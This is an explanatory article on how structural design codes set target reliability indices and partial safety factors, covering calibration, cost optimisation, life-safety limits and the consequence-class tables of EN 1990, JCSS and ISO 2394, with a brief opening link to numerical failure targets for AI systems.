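# Target Reliability Indices and Partial Safety Factors in Structural Design Codes, and Their Lessons for AI Failure Targets

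## The reliability index and the check a designer performs

Structural design codes are the rules engineers follow when they choose the size and material of beams, columns, walls and foundations. Many are based on a target probability that a part of the structure will fail. Code writers express this target as a number called the reliability index, written β, and convert it into partial factors, which are fixed numbers that increase the loads and reduce the strengths in a designer's calculations. A designer can therefore work to a probability target without calculating a probability. A numerical limit on the chance that an artificial intelligence system fails would similarly require somebody to choose the number and somebody else to be able to show that a given system meets it.

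The Joint Committee on Structural Safety (JCSS) is an international group of specialists whose Probabilistic Model Code gives standard methods and probability models for calculating how reliable a structure is. The Eurocodes are ten European standards, numbered EN 1990 to EN 1999, for the design of buildings and other civil engineering works. EN 1990 sets out the principles that the other nine share.

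### The overall safety factor

Suppose a beam holds up a roof, with snow as its main load. The snow bends the beam, and engineers measure the bending as a moment, in kilonewton-metres (kNm). If beams of this type can resist 200 kNm on average before they fail, and the heaviest snow in fifty years produces 100 kNm on average, dividing the first number by the second gives an overall safety factor of 2. Older, deterministic codes used factors of this sort. According to Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Eurocodes reliability basics*, the safety coefficients in those codes had to cover every uncertainty at once, including the random scatter of loads and strengths.

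The beam's probability of failure depends on how much strength varies from beam to beam and how much snowfall varies from one fifty-year period to the next, so the safety factor of 2 alone does not determine it. With modest scatter around the averages, the beam has about 3 chances in 100,000 of failing in fifty years. If the scatter doubles while the averages, and therefore the safety factor, stay the same, the chance rises to about 1 in 44.

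The problem gets worse when one factor has to cover many different beams. Köhler (2020), in *Calibration*, a set of lecture notes, considers a beam supported at each end, with a permanent load spread along its length and a variable load at its middle. The permanent load has a standard deviation of 15% of its mean, and the variable load 40%. For a span of 6 metres, a single factor of 2.51 gives Köhler's target failure probability of about 1 in 75,000 a year. With the same factor, his formula gives a probability of about 1 in 13,000 for a 3-metre span and 1 in 800,000 for a 12-metre span. The bending moment from the permanent load grows with the square of the span, while the moment from the variable load grows only in proportion to it, so the more predictable load dominates in long beams and the less predictable one in short beams. Using one factor therefore makes the 12-metre beam about sixty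 times less likely to fail than the 3-metre beam, although nobody intended that difference.

### From the limit state to β

To calculate a probability of failure, engineers first need a precise definition of failure. *Eurocode* (2002), the first-generation text of EN 1990 from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), defines limit states as "states beyond which the structure no longer fulfils the relevant design criteria". Ultimate limit states concern collapse and similar failures, while serviceability limit states concern problems in ordinary use, such as a floor that sags or vibrates too much.

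A limit state becomes a function, g, that is positive while the structure survives and zero or negative once it fails. In the simplest case

g = R − E

where R is the resistance, here the moment the beam can bear, and E is the load effect, here the moment that the snow produces. (The Eurocodes call loads "actions", and E the "effect of actions".) The failure probability, Pf, is the probability that g is zero or less within a stated period. If R and E are independent and both follow the normal, bell-shaped distribution, then g is normal too. Its mean is the difference of the two means, and its variance is the sum of the two variances. The reliability index is the mean of g divided by its standard deviation:

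β = (μR − μE) / √(σR² + σE²)

Here μ stands for a mean and σ for a standard deviation. Give the roof beam a standard deviation of 20 kNm on its resistance and 15 kNm on its load effect. The mean margin is 200 − 100 = 100, the standard deviation of the margin is √(400 + 225) = 25, and β is 100/25 = 4.0. The average margin is four standard deviations wide, and the beam fails only if chance uses up all of it. The probability of that is

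Pf = Φ(−β)

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which gives the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below a given number. Φ(−4.0) is 0.000032, or about 3 in 100,000. With both standard deviations doubled, β drops to 2.0 and Pf rises to 2.3%, the 1 in 44 above.

Loads and strengths often do not follow normal distributions, and then the mean and standard deviation of g no longer give the exact probability. The definition in JCSS's *Reliability*, a chapter of the Probabilistic Model Code, gets round this by starting from the probability: calculate Pf with whatever distributions apply, then set β = −Φ⁻¹(Pf). Used this way, β is the failure probability written on a more convenient scale, as in this conversion table from EN 1990:

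| Reliability index β | Failure probability Pf |
|---|---|
| 1.28 | 1 in 10 |
| 2.32 | 1 in 100 |
| 3.09 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 3.72 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 4.27 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 4.75 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 5.20 | 1 in 10,000,000 |

A small increase in β corresponds to a large drop in the probability of failure. At the low-probability end of the table, raising β by about 0.5 divides that probability by ten.

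Neither number means much without the period of time it covers, which engineers call the reference period and usually set at one year or fifty. A roof has more chances to meet a record snowfall in fifty winters than in one, so the same beam has a higher failure probability, and a lower β, over the longer period. If the main uncertainty comes from loads whose yearly maxima are independent of one another, CEN gives the conversion from one year to n years as

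Φ(βn) = [Φ(β1)]ⁿ

A failure probability of 1 in a million per year (β = 4.75) becomes about 5 in 100,000 over fifty years (β ≈ 3.9). Comparing the one-year index of one beam with the fifty-year index of an identical beam therefore makes the first look much safer.

The calculation also concerns a single part of the structure. The JCSS distinguishes component reliability, which covers one member with one dominant failure mode, from system reliability, which covers a structure of many members or one member with several failure modes of about equal importance. Probabilistic design deals mainly with components. However, the JCSS says that system collapse is usually the most serious consequence, and it asks for an assessment of how likely collapse is after one component fails.

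### Four levels of verification

*Reliability requirements for structural engineering decision making*, a draft discussion note by Köhler (2020), describes three levels at which engineers can use probability in design decisions under ISO 2394, the international standard on structural reliability: risk-informed, reliability-based and semi-probabilistic. Engineers commonly count four levels, because they split the reliability-based level by whether the failure probability is fully calculated or approximated.

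At Level 4 the engineer does a full analysis of risk and cost instead of designing to a fixed probability of failure. The engineer estimates each possible design's construction cost, its probability of failure, the losses a failure would cause (including deaths and injuries), and the cost of replacing the structure when it becomes obsolete, then looks for the design with the lowest expected total cost. Köhler reserves this method for exceptional situations and warns that it takes a great deal of expertise. He also cautions that the resulting "risk" depends on the analysis and its assumptions, and is not an absolute property of the physical structure.

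Level 3 methods leave out costs and start from a required failure probability. The engineer takes the joint probability distribution of all the uncertain quantities and adds up the probability of every combination for which g is zero or less. For the roof beam, these are the combinations in which the load effect equals or exceeds the resistance. CEN notes that these methods in principle give correct answers to the problem as stated, but that code writers seldom use them for calibration because the statistical data are often missing.

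Level 2 replaces the summation with a geometric method, the first-order reliability method. The engineer measures each variable in standard deviations from its own mean, so that the average beam under the average snow load sits at the origin of a graph. The limit state becomes a line across the graph, with survival on one side and failure on the other. The shortest distance from the origin to that line is β. For the roof beam, the nearest point on the line has a resistance 3.2 standard deviations below its mean and a load effect 2.4 standard deviations above its mean. Both equal 136 kNm (200 − 64 and 100 + 36), and the distance is √(3.2² + 2.4²) = 4.0, as before. If this beam fails, it will most likely be because a rather low resistance coincided with a rather heavy snow load, with both values near 136 kNm.

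The geometry gives the exact probability here because the line is straight and both variables are normal. When the boundary curves, the result is an approximation, which CEN considers accurate enough for most structural purposes. The JCSS asks that an approximate method overstate β by no more than 5% of the target level. Even an error of about that size can make the reported failure probability less than half the true one. If a method reports 4.0 for a beam whose true index is 3.8, the real failure probability is about 7 in 100,000 and the reported one is about 3 in 100,000.

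Level 1 is the partial-factor check, also called semi-probabilistic. The designer multiplies the loads by set factors, divides the strength by another, and compares the results. Köhler calls it the method of choice for most structural design problems and the default of most codes. Higher levels can account for more of the details of a case, but simple rules are easier to standardise for a wide range of ordinary structures, so code writers use the higher levels to tune the lower ones. Committees therefore do most of the probabilistic work, years before anyone designs a particular building. In almost all everyday design, a probability target reaches the designer only as a few fixed multipliers.

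### The partial-factor check

The check begins with a characteristic value for each load and each strength, a deliberately cautious figure that the code requires as input. EN 1990 normally sets the characteristic strength at the 5% fractile, the value that only one test specimen in twenty would fall below. For snow, wind and other climatic loads, the characteristic value is the load that has a 2% chance of being exceeded in any one year, which means it is exceeded about once in fifty years on average.

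Characteristic values alone would not make a safe building. If the years are independent, the chance that at least one snowfall in fifty years exceeds the characteristic load is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. The partial factor, γ, supplies the rest of the margin. It covers the possibility that a load turns out worse than its characteristic value or a material weaker, and usually also errors in the engineer's model and small deviations in dimensions. Applying it turns a characteristic value into a design value. The design passes if the design load effect, Ed, is no greater than the design resistance, Rd:

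Ed ≤ Rd

or, in the simplest case, with the subscript k for characteristic values,

γF × Ek ≤ Rk / γM

where γF is the factor on the load and γM the factor on the resistance.

For the same roof beam, the 5% fractile of resistance is 200 − 1.645 × 20, or about 167 kNm. The characteristic snow effect is about 95 kNm, a little below the average fifty-year maximum of 100. EN 1990 recommends a factor of 1.5 on variable loads such as snow, which makes the design load effect about 142 kNm. If the code for the beam's material sets γM at 1.15, the design resistance is about 145 kNm, so the beam passes narrowly. Its β of 4.0 is also only a little above 3.8, the fifty-year value that EN 1990 gives for ordinary buildings, but the designer would not know that because the check does not calculate β.

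Real members carry several loads at once. For permanent loads such as the weight of the roof itself, EN 1990 recommends a factor of 1.35, lower than the 1.5 on variable loads. When two variable loads act together, the designer takes one at full value and reduces the other, because the heaviest snow and the strongest wind are unlikely to arrive together. If the weight of the roof produces a moment of 40 kNm, the snow 30 and the wind 10, the design load effect is

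1.35 × 40 + 1.5 × 30 + 1.5 × 0.6 × 10 = 108 kNm

where 0.6 is the recommended reduction for wind on buildings. The designer then repeats the sum with the wind at full value and the snow reduced, and keeps the larger total.

Separate factors also remove much of the unevenness in reliability that a single factor leaves between short and long spans. In his lecture notes, Köhler tuned both formats to the same range of spans and added up the squared differences between the β each design achieved and the target of 4.2. The total was 1.88 with the best single factor and 0.026 with three partial factors, one each for strength, permanent load and variable load. His example suits the method well because it has only three uncertain quantities, all normally distributed. The reason for the gain is general, though, because a factor on the unpredictable variable load matters more where that load dominates.

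The values 1.35 and 1.5 are recommendations. Each country can set its own in a national annex to the standard, and the European Commission's *Eurocodes* (2022) explains that such choices are left open because climate, ways of life and levels of protection differ. A designer may also skip the factors and design directly by probabilistic methods, and the relevant authority can set conditions for doing so. Verification in the second generation of the standard still rests "primarily on the partial factor method", according to UNI's *Scope of FprEN 1990*, the Italian standards body's summary of the final draft. IHS's *Eurocode* (2002), a catalogue entry, lists a 2023 British edition as the successor to the 2002 text, which remains the applicable standard in the United Kingdom while engineers prepare for the change.

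## How target reliability levels were chosen

### The first published targets

For most of their history, structural codes specified safety factors but not failure probabilities. Until the 1960s, a typical American code limited the stress in a member to a fraction of the stress at which the material yields. A limit of 60%, for example, gives a safety factor of 5/3. In *Probability-Based Load Criteria for Structural Design*, a short history for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, the engineer Bruce Ellingwood writes that committees chose these factors by judgement and that nobody knew the resulting risk of failure. He thinks this worked well as long as building technology changed slowly enough for engineers to learn from experience.

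A series of disasters in the late 1960s and 1970s, including the 1971 San Fernando earthquake and the 1978 collapse of the Hartford Civic Arena roof in a winter storm, exposed weaknesses in the codes. Over the same years, researchers developed practical methods for calculating β, so code committees could for the first time calculate the reliability of buildings designed to their rules.

Vrouwenvelder (2023), in *Target reliability in (building) codes of practice*, dates the first formal targets in codes to after 1985 and the research behind them to the preceding fifteen years. His timeline starts in 1971 with Ligtenberg, who worked with the Joint Committee on Structural Safety (JCSS) and the Dutch research organisation TNO, but it lists no target value for him. In 1976 the European concrete committee (CEB) issued the JCSS's *First order reliability concepts for design codes*, which documented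 the method for code writers. A CEB bulletin of the same year proposed a β of 4.3. The Nordic building-regulations committee (NKB) followed with 4.2 in 1978, and the German standards institute (DIN) with 4.7 in 1981. In the United States, Galambos, Ellingwood and colleagues settled on 3.0 for the most common loads in a study whose journal version is *Probability Based Load Criteria* (1982).

The Nordic and German values are for one year and the American value is for fifty, so the three look further apart than they are. The table converts all three to a fifty-year period, assuming that each year's risk is independent of the others.

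| Proposal | Published β | Period | β over fifty years | Failure probability over fifty years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NKB, 1978 | 4.2 | 1 year | 3.2 | 1 in 1,500 |
| DIN, 1981 | 4.7 | 1 year | 3.8 | 1 in 15,000 |
| Galambos and colleagues, 1982 | 3.0 | 50 years | 3.0 | 1 in 740 |

The CEB's 4.3 is harder to compare with the others because it would be slightly stricter than the Nordic value as a one-year index, but much stricter than the German value as a fifty-year index. EN 1990 now uses the German pair, 4.7 for one year and 3.8 for fifty, for ordinary buildings.

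Even after the conversion, the German target allows about one-twentieth of the failures that the American target allows. National targets still differed in 2000, when a survey by the International Association for Bridge and Structural Engineering, reproduced by Vrouwenvelder, found one-year targets between roughly 3.1 and 5.0 in twelve countries. Some of that spread exists because countries set several targets for structures of different importance. The NKB report and a CEB bulletin of 1980 already did this. One graded β by the loss of life and money a failure would cause, and the other by the seriousness of the failure and whether the member would give way gradually or suddenly. Both gave one-year targets from 3.1 to 5.2, with 4.2 in the middle.

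*Current Safety Acceptance Criteria in Codes and Standards* (2008), a conference review, lists three main ways code writers choose target reliability levels: calibration to previous codes, cost-benefit optimisation and limits based on human safety.

### Calibration to past practice

In the summer of 1979, Ellingwood, Theodore Galambos, James MacGregor and Allin Cornell met at the National Bureau of Standards (now NIST) to write a single set of load factors for every common building material. The bureau published their report in June 1980. It was meant for A58, the American standard on building loads. To calculate the load factors, they needed a target β, which they took from the codes already in use.

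The calibration began with members that only just satisfied the 1979 rules for steel, reinforced concrete, aluminium, masonry and laminated timber. It used statistics on strength and load to calculate each member's reliability index, β, for a fifty-year period, with the same method throughout. The calculation was repeated for different proportions of permanent and variable load.

The results varied far more than one would expect from the old safety factors. For floors, β was typically 2.5 for steel beams and 2.8 for reinforced concrete beams. For roofs under snow, it was 2.9 and 3.1 respectively. Some steel tension members had a β near 1.5. A brick wall in compression had a β of 7.4 if it was built under inspection and 4.7 without inspection. A β of 7.4 corresponds to less than one failure in a trillion, which nobody could have chosen as a target or could ever verify.

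The four engineers set their target reliability index at 3.0 for permanent load combined with either floor load or snow. Many beams and columns already had indices between 2.5 and 3.0, and the profession generally agreed that such designs were satisfactory. The four also argued that codes should change cautiously, so the new factors should produce much the same buildings overall while removing the worst inconsistencies.

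Existing designs were less reliable under wind and earthquake loads. Where wind was the main load, β fell towards 2, partly because the codes allowed stresses a third higher when wind was included. For earthquakes, steel beams had a β of about 2.0 in Boston and 1.5 in Los Angeles. The engineers accepted these lower levels and set targets of 2.5 for combinations with wind and 1.75 for combinations with earthquake. A β of 1.75 corresponds to a nominal 1-in-25 chance that a member reaches its limit state within fifty years.

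They gave reasons to think the true risk was smaller. The calculation ignored the fact that walls and cladding carry some of the wind load and that a weak member can pass load to stronger neighbours. Buildings also did not seem to be failing at the rate it implied. Still, the report left the profession to decide whether the wind and earthquake calculations were too pessimistic, whether floors and roofs were safer than necessary, whether a lower target was justified for rare loads, or whether the wind and earthquake factors should rise. The A58 standard adopted the load criteria in 1982, and by NIST's account the criteria stayed essentially unchanged through the 1998 edition.

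Calibration is appealing because it needs no agreement on the value of a life or the cost of a collapse. It also tolerates some error in the statistics. If the engineers overestimated how much floor loads vary, the calculated β of existing beams would be too low, and so would the target they took from it. When they used the same statistics to turn that target into factors, much of the error would cancel, and the new beams would still resemble the old ones. However, a target of 3.0 has a clear meaning only alongside the statistics that produced it.

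Targets based on past practice also carry over its faults. Nowak and Kaszyńska conclude in *Target reliability for new, existing and historical structures* that if no problems have been reported with a class of structures, the existing code is adequate and possibly conservative. They suggest taking the lowest calculated β as the target, whereas the Bureau's engineers had taken a typical value. The choice matters a great deal. For bridge girders designed to the American specifications of 2002, Nowak and Kaszyńska calculated β values in bending from 1.90 to 4.07, which correspond to failure probabilities of about 1 in 35 and 1 in 43,000.

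A good safety record cannot show which target is right. It can show that a class of structures rarely fails, but a β of 4 and a β of 7 both produce almost no failures, so the record does not reveal the waste in an overly strict rule. A rule that is too weak can also look sound for decades if no storm or earthquake has been severe enough to expose it.

### Minimising total cost

Cost optimisation sets the target by the Level 4 approach, weighing construction cost against the expected losses from failure. In Vrouwenvelder's simplified version, X is a design parameter that makes the structure safer, such as the depth of a beam. The total expected cost is

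C = C0 + C1·X + n·Cf·exp(−X/a)

where C0 is the part of the construction cost that does not depend on X, C1 is the price of one more unit of X, n is the number of years in use, and Cf is the cost of a failure. The term exp(−X/a) is the annual failure probability, Pf, which falls steeply as X grows. Adding an amount a to X divides the failure probability by about 2.7.

Making the beam deeper raises the second term and lowers the third. The total is lowest where its derivative with respect to X is zero:

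C1 − (n·Cf/a)·exp(−X/a) = 0

Since exp(−X/a) is Pf, this rearranges to

Pf = a·C1 / (n·Cf)

The product a·C1 is the price of dividing the failure probability by 2.7. Suppose that price is 1% of the construction cost, the building will stand for fifty years, and a failure would cost three times as much as construction. Then

Pf = 0.01 / (50 × 3) = 0.000067

or about 7 in 100,000 a year, a one-year β of 3.8. If a failure would cost thirty times the construction cost, the optimum falls to about 7 in a million, and β rises to 4.35. The extra safety is cheap. Dividing the failure probability by ten takes 2.3 units of a, so it adds 2.3% to the cost of construction.

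Missing the optimum also adds little to the total expected cost, particularly on the safe side. In the first example, a failure probability twice the optimum adds only 0.3% of the construction cost. A failure probability ten times the optimum adds 6.7%, while one-tenth of the optimum adds 1.4%. A code writer who is unsure of the inputs therefore has an economic reason to set the target reliability somewhat high.

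The simple formula counts a loss in year fifty the same as a loss in year one, and it leaves out what happens after a failure. Rüdiger Rackwitz developed a fuller version in a 2000 article whose title called optimisation "the basis of code-making". He considered a structure that society rebuilds each time it fails, and he discounted future costs at an interest rate. *Target Reliability*, the chapter of the JCSS Probabilistic Model Code that recommends target values, also assumes systematic rebuilding or repair. The JCSS says that its values come from cost-benefit analysis of simple example structures and are compatible with calibration studies.

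Köhler's 2025 slides, *Target Reliability II*, explain the calculation behind those values. The optimum depends on the cost of safety, the cost of rebuilding plus the other losses from failure, the interest rate, and the rate at which structures become obsolete. If the exponential formula above still describes the failure probability, the sum of the interest and obsolescence rates replaces 1/n. With interest at 3% and 2% of structures becoming obsolete each year, that sum is 0.05 instead of 0.02. Including interest therefore raises the optimal failure probability in the first example by a factor of 2.5, from 7 to 17 in 100,000 a year.

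A code also needs one target for a whole class of buildings, although each building has its own optimum. Köhler describes this as a game between the code writer and chance. The code writer picks a target β, chance determines which structure is built, the designer sizes it to meet β, and chance then determines the loads and strengths. The best target minimizes the expected cost over all the structures that might be built, so some will be stronger than their own optimum and some weaker.

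The main difficulty is that Cf has to include deaths. Suppose a building costs 10 million to construct, and a collapse would kill ten people and do 30 million of damage. If the analyst values each life at 1 million, the total loss is four times the construction cost and the optimal failure probability is 5 in 100,000 a year. At 10 million a life, the loss is thirteen times the construction cost and the optimum is 1.5 in 100,000. Liu, Frangopol and colleagues (2021), in *Determining Target Reliability Index of Structures Based on Cost Optimization*, warn that optimisation can produce inconsistent targets for this reason, leading to too little spending on safety in some cases and too much in others. Nowak and Kaszyńska accept cost and consequences as the right criteria in principle, but fall back on existing codes because the data for calculating an optimum are difficult to obtain.

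### Limits on the risk to life

A code writer can limit the chance that any one person dies in a structural failure, instead of putting a price on each death. Steenbergen and Vrouwenvelder (2010), in *Safety philosophy for existing structures and partial factors for traffic loads*, derive such a limit for the Netherlands. A Dutch person's chance of dying in an accident of any kind is about 1 in 10,000 a year. They argue that society would not accept that large a risk from buildings, and set the limit ten times lower, at 1 in 100,000 a year.

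A person dies only if the structure fails and the failure kills them. The limit on the failure probability is therefore

Pf × P(death given failure) ≤ 1 in 100,000 a year

Steenbergen and Vrouwenvelder assign a chance of death to each of the Eurocode's three consequence classes, which sort structures by how serious a failure would be.

| Consequence class | Chance of death given failure | Largest annual Pf | Smallest one-year β |
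|---|---|---|---|
| CC1 (small loss of life) | 0.001 | 1 in 100 | 2.3 |
| CC2 (considerable) | 0.03 | 3 in 10,000 | 3.4 |
| CC3 (high) | 0.3 | 3 in 100,000 | 4.0 |

This limit rarely affects the target for ordinary new buildings. The cost optimum of 7 in 100,000 from the first example is already less than a quarter of the CC2 limit. The limit matters where safety is expensive, because the cost-optimal failure probability is then higher.

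The permitted failure probability depends on the table's middle column, the chance of death if the structure fails, which is the hardest to estimate. That chance differs between a beam that sags for days before it breaks and a column that snaps without warning. It also depends on how many people are underneath and whether they can get out. If the true figure for a CC2 building were 0.3 instead of 0.03, the permitted failure probability would fall by a factor of ten. Vrouwenvelder lists the difficulty of estimating this figure first among his comments on the method. He also points out that the criterion leaves out injuries, and that a regulator may multiply the 1 in 100,000 by a factor that depends on the cost of safety measures and on how far people take the risk voluntarily.

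An individual limit also ignores how many people are exposed, so it treats a house and a concert hall alike if each occupant faces the same risk. According to Vrouwenvelder's *Target reliabilities in codes of practice*, most codes focus mainly on the total number of people a collapse might kill, and the individual limits in some countries can be stricter.

The life quality index approaches the problem through what a society can afford. Jatin Nathwani, Niels Lind and Mahesh Pandey set it out in a 1997 book, *Affordable Safety by Choice*. In its original form the index is

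L = g^w × e^(1−w)

where g is income per person, e is life expectancy, and w is the share of life that people spend working. Safety spending lowers g, because the money cannot go to anything else, and raises e, because fewer people die early. A measure is worthwhile if L does not fall. For small changes, this means that the most a society should spend, as a fraction of income, is (1 − w)/w times the fractional gain in life expectancy. With w at one-eighth, the multiplier is 7. A measure that adds 0.01% to an 80-year life expectancy, about three days, would justify spending up to 0.07% of income, or 28 a year for somebody earning 40,000.

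The same reasoning, applied to deaths, gives the amount society should be willing to pay to prevent one, called the societal willingness to pay. In Köhler's account, this amount sets a minimum level of safety investment. The calculation is the same as for the cost optimum, except that the expected number of deaths multiplied by the willingness to pay replaces the cost of failure. For a building that costs 10 million, with twenty expected deaths if it fails and a willingness to pay of 3 million for each, the loss is six times the construction cost. Over fifty years, the simple formula gives a maximum failure probability of 3.3 in 100,000 a year, or a β of 4.0.

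Liu, Frangopol and colleagues propose calculating one β from the owner's economic optimum, which leaves out deaths, and another from the life-safety requirement, then using the larger as the target. If the building above had economic losses of three times its construction cost, the economic optimum would be a β of 3.8, so the target would be the life-safety value of 4.0.

This approach still puts a price on a life, but makes that price easier to see. The life quality index derives it from income and working time, so a poorer country gets a smaller figure and, unless safety is cheaper there too, a lower minimum β. The method also needs an estimate of how many people would die in a collapse, which introduces the same uncertainty that affects individual limits.

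### Lower targets for existing structures

An engineer can make a new beam stronger by specifying a deeper one at little extra cost. Strengthening the same beam ten years later may mean closing the building, removing ceilings and propping up the floor, so a·C1 in the cost formula is much larger for the existing beam. If a·C1 is 10% of the construction cost instead of 1%, the optimal failure probability in the first example rises from 7 in 100,000 to 7 in 10,000 a year, and the one-year β falls from 3.8 to 3.2.

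The short remaining life of an old structure has a less obvious effect. Multiplying both sides of the optimum by n gives

n·Pf = a·C1 / Cf

The left side is roughly the failure probability over the whole remaining life, and n does not appear on the right, so the lifetime target stays the same however long the structure will stand. Steenbergen and Vrouwenvelder also conclude that a shorter design life is no reason to lower β. The annual risk does change, because a lifetime β of 3.8 allows a failure probability of about 1 in 10,000 whether the building stands for fifty years or one.

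The limit on individual risk matters for short design lives because the danger to someone living in a building with one year left doesn't depend on the building's remaining financial value. To prevent very short design lives from producing high annual risks, the Dutch code requires engineers to use a period of at least 15 years for structures where failure threatens life.

Steenbergen and Vrouwenvelder set two levels for existing structures. Below the "unfit for use" level, the authorities must order the structure closed and adapted. The repair level applies when an owner strengthens it. They took the unfit level as 1.5 below the β for new structures, on the basis of what they call a crude economic optimisation, and then raised it wherever the individual-risk limit was stricter. They set the repair level 0.5 below the new one for a more practical reason. That was the average gap between the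 old Dutch code and the Eurocode, so most buildings that had satisfied the old rules would pass. For structures where wind is not the main load, the results are:

| Consequence class | New | Repair | Unfit for use |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC1 | 3.3 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| CC2 | 3.8 | 3.3 | 2.5 |
| CC3 | 4.3 | 3.8 | 3.3 |

Economic optimisation alone would have set the unfit level at a reliability index of 2.3 for CC2 and 2.8 for CC3. The final values combine all three methods. The repair values come from calibration, the general reduction from optimisation, and the minimum from individual risk.

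Nowak and Kaszyńska recommend a β of 4.0 over fifty years for a main member whose failure would bring down the structure because no other member could take its load. For an assessment covering only the next five years, they recommend 3.5, reasoning that regular inspection reduces uncertainty, and they subtract another 1.0 if the structure already exists. The resulting β of 2.5 over five years corresponds to an annual failure probability of about 1 in 800, four times the Dutch individual-risk limit for a CC2 structure. The comparison is rough because the two figures rest on different statistics, but it suggests that reductions which seem reasonable one at a time can add up to more than a life-safety limit would allow.

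They treat historical buildings differently. A collapsed medieval bridge cannot be replaced, so they recommend targets at least as high as those for new structures, and sometimes higher. They still base this on the consequences of failure, although an engineer can't put most of those consequences in a formula.

More recent work has moved from lifetime targets to annual ones. Steenbergen, Rózsás and Vrouwenvelder, in *Target reliability of new and existing structures* (2018), note that codes usually recommend β for one year or fifty years without linking it to the working life of the structure. They use cost optimisation to set an annual failure rate for new and existing structures, including deteriorating ones. The rate depends on the marginal cost of safety, the consequences of failure, and the uncertainty in loads and strength. De Vries, Steenbergen and Maljaars, in *Annual reliability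 requirements for bridges and viaducts* (2023), also use annual targets for existing bridges. An annual limit suits a corroding bridge better than a lifetime limit, because a bridge can meet a fifty-year target even if most of the risk falls in the last five years.

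## Target indices by consequence class and their legal force

### The JCSS targets

The JCSS recommends annual targets, sorted by the consequences of failure and the relative cost of making the structure safer. The targets apply to ultimate limit states, and the JCSS calls them tentative. The probabilities in the table are the committee's own rounded figures.

| Relative cost of safety | Minor consequences | Moderate consequences | Large consequences |
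|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 3.1 (1 in 1,000) | 3.3 (1 in 2,000) | 3.7 (1 in 10,000) |
| Normal | 3.7 (1 in 10,000) | 4.2 (1 in 100,000) | 4.4 (1 in 200,000) |
| Small | 4.2 (1 in 100,000) | 4.4 (1 in 200,000) | 4.7 (1 in 1,000,000) |

The middle value, 4.2, is for the design situation that the JCSS regards as the most common. The cost of safety affects the target more than the consequences of failure do. Going from large to small cost divides the permitted failure probability by 100 in every column, while going from minor to large consequences divides it by 10 or 20.

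A structure's consequence class depends on the ratio ρ, which is the construction cost plus the direct cost of a failure, divided by the construction cost. Consequences are minor if ρ is below about 2, meaning a failure would cost less than construction did. This class usually includes farm buildings, silos and masts, and the risk to life is small. Consequences are moderate if ρ is between 2 and 5, as for offices, factories and apartment buildings, and large if it is between 5 and 10, as for main bridges, theatres, hospitals and high-rise buildings. For example, an office block that cost 10 million to build and would cause 30 million of losses if it collapsed has a ρ of 4, so its consequences are moderate.

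The JCSS does not explain which losses count as direct. Holický, Marková and Sýkora (2014) point out this gap in *Target Reliability Levels in Present Standards* and choose to also include indirect losses. On their reading, the same office block could move up a class if its failure would cost the tenants a year's business.

When ρ is above 10 and the failure cost is also large in absolute terms, the JCSS gives no target. It recommends a full cost-benefit analysis and warns that the structure might not be worth building at all. A reliability target can't rule out a structure, because a designer can meet any target by adding material. Suppose a structure costs 10 million and its failure would cause 100 billion of damage. Even with an annual failure probability of 1 in a million, the expected loss over fifty years is 5 million, half the cost of construction. Whether that is acceptable depends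 on how much the structure is worth to its users, which β doesn't measure.

The normal row of the cost scale assumes a coefficient of variation between 0.1 and 0.3 for the total loads and resistances. If either exceeds 0.4, as with many earthquake loads, high reliability becomes prohibitively expensive and the JCSS advises a lower target. If both are below 0.1, a little extra material adds a lot of safety, so the target should be higher. The JCSS also sets lower targets for existing structures and allows a reduction of half a class or a whole class for structures meant to last less than about ten years.

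The JCSS also recommends a higher target for a member that would collapse suddenly than for one that would give some warning, and a higher one for a structure with several equally likely ways to fail. It gives no figure for either increase. All the values describe the structure as designed, so they leave out failures caused by human error.

An economic study of a stadium roof shows how hard it can be to place a real structure in a consequence class. In *Economically Optimum Structural Design*, Holicky, Diamantidis and Sykora consider an open stadium for 4,000 spectators whose roof hangs on forty steel cantilevers, with snow as the main load. The roof costs €1 million. A partial collapse would cost €250,000 for demolition and €200,000 to €400,000 for cancelled or moved events. Deaths are harder to estimate. The expected number is 2 to 25 if the roof falls on a winter crowd, but the stadium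 is crowded for only about three hours in every two weeks of winter. Averaged over the season, the expected number of deaths is between 0.03 and 1.7.

They value each death at €2 million and double the total to allow for injuries. The cost of failure then lies between about €0.6 million and €7.5 million, and ρ between 1.6 and 8.5, so the same roof could belong in any of the three JCSS classes. However, the optimal annual β changes only from 4.3 to 4.6. Even if the whole roof collapsed and ρ rose to about 29, the optimum would be 4.8. For this roof, at least, a very uncertain estimate of the losses still gives a fairly definite target.

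### The EN 1990 and ISO 2394 targets

The first-generation EN 1990 has a simpler table, which Holický and colleagues reproduce with examples:

| Consequence class | Examples | β for one year | β for fifty years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC1 (low) | Agricultural buildings | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| CC2 (medium) | Homes and offices | 4.7 | 3.8 |
| CC3 (high) | Grandstands, public buildings | 5.2 | 4.3 |

The standard calls the matching levels of safety reliability classes RC1 to RC3, but each one corresponds to a consequence class.

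EN 1990 is much stricter than the JCSS. For an office building, EN 1990's target index of 4.7 allows an annual failure probability of about 1.3 in a million, while the JCSS's 4.2 allows about 13 in a million, or ten times as many failures. The ratio is about 8 for low consequences and about 50 for high consequences. The lowest class in EN 1990 has the same annual target as an ordinary office building in the JCSS table. In the stadium study, the optimum of 4.3 to 4.6 allows 20 to 85 times as many failures as EN 1990's 5.2. Holicky and colleagues attribute the gap to the stadium being nearly always empty when heavy snow falls.

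EN 1990 also has no scale for the cost of safety, the factor that affects the JCSS targets most. According to Vrouwenvelder, most national and regional codes leave it out too, although it is implicit in the lower requirements some codes set for accidental loads or existing structures. He also notes that most codes do not deal well with the time people need to escape a fire.

The third set of targets comes from ISO 2394. Its 1998 edition gave example lifetime targets ranging from 0, for small consequences where safety is expensive, to 4.3, for great consequences where it is cheap. A 2014 final draft of the present edition adopted the JCSS's annual table and added minimum targets based on the life quality index: 3.1 where saving lives is relatively expensive, 3.7 where the cost is in between and 4.2 where it is cheap. These minimums equal the JCSS values for minor consequences. The JCSS target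 of 4.2 for an ordinary office building is therefore well above the middle minimum of 3.7.

The next table puts the values for normal or moderate costs of safety on a fifty-year basis so that they can be compared. It assumes that each year's risk is independent.

| Consequences | EN 1990 | ISO 2394 (1998) | JCSS, converted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3.3 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Medium | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.2 |
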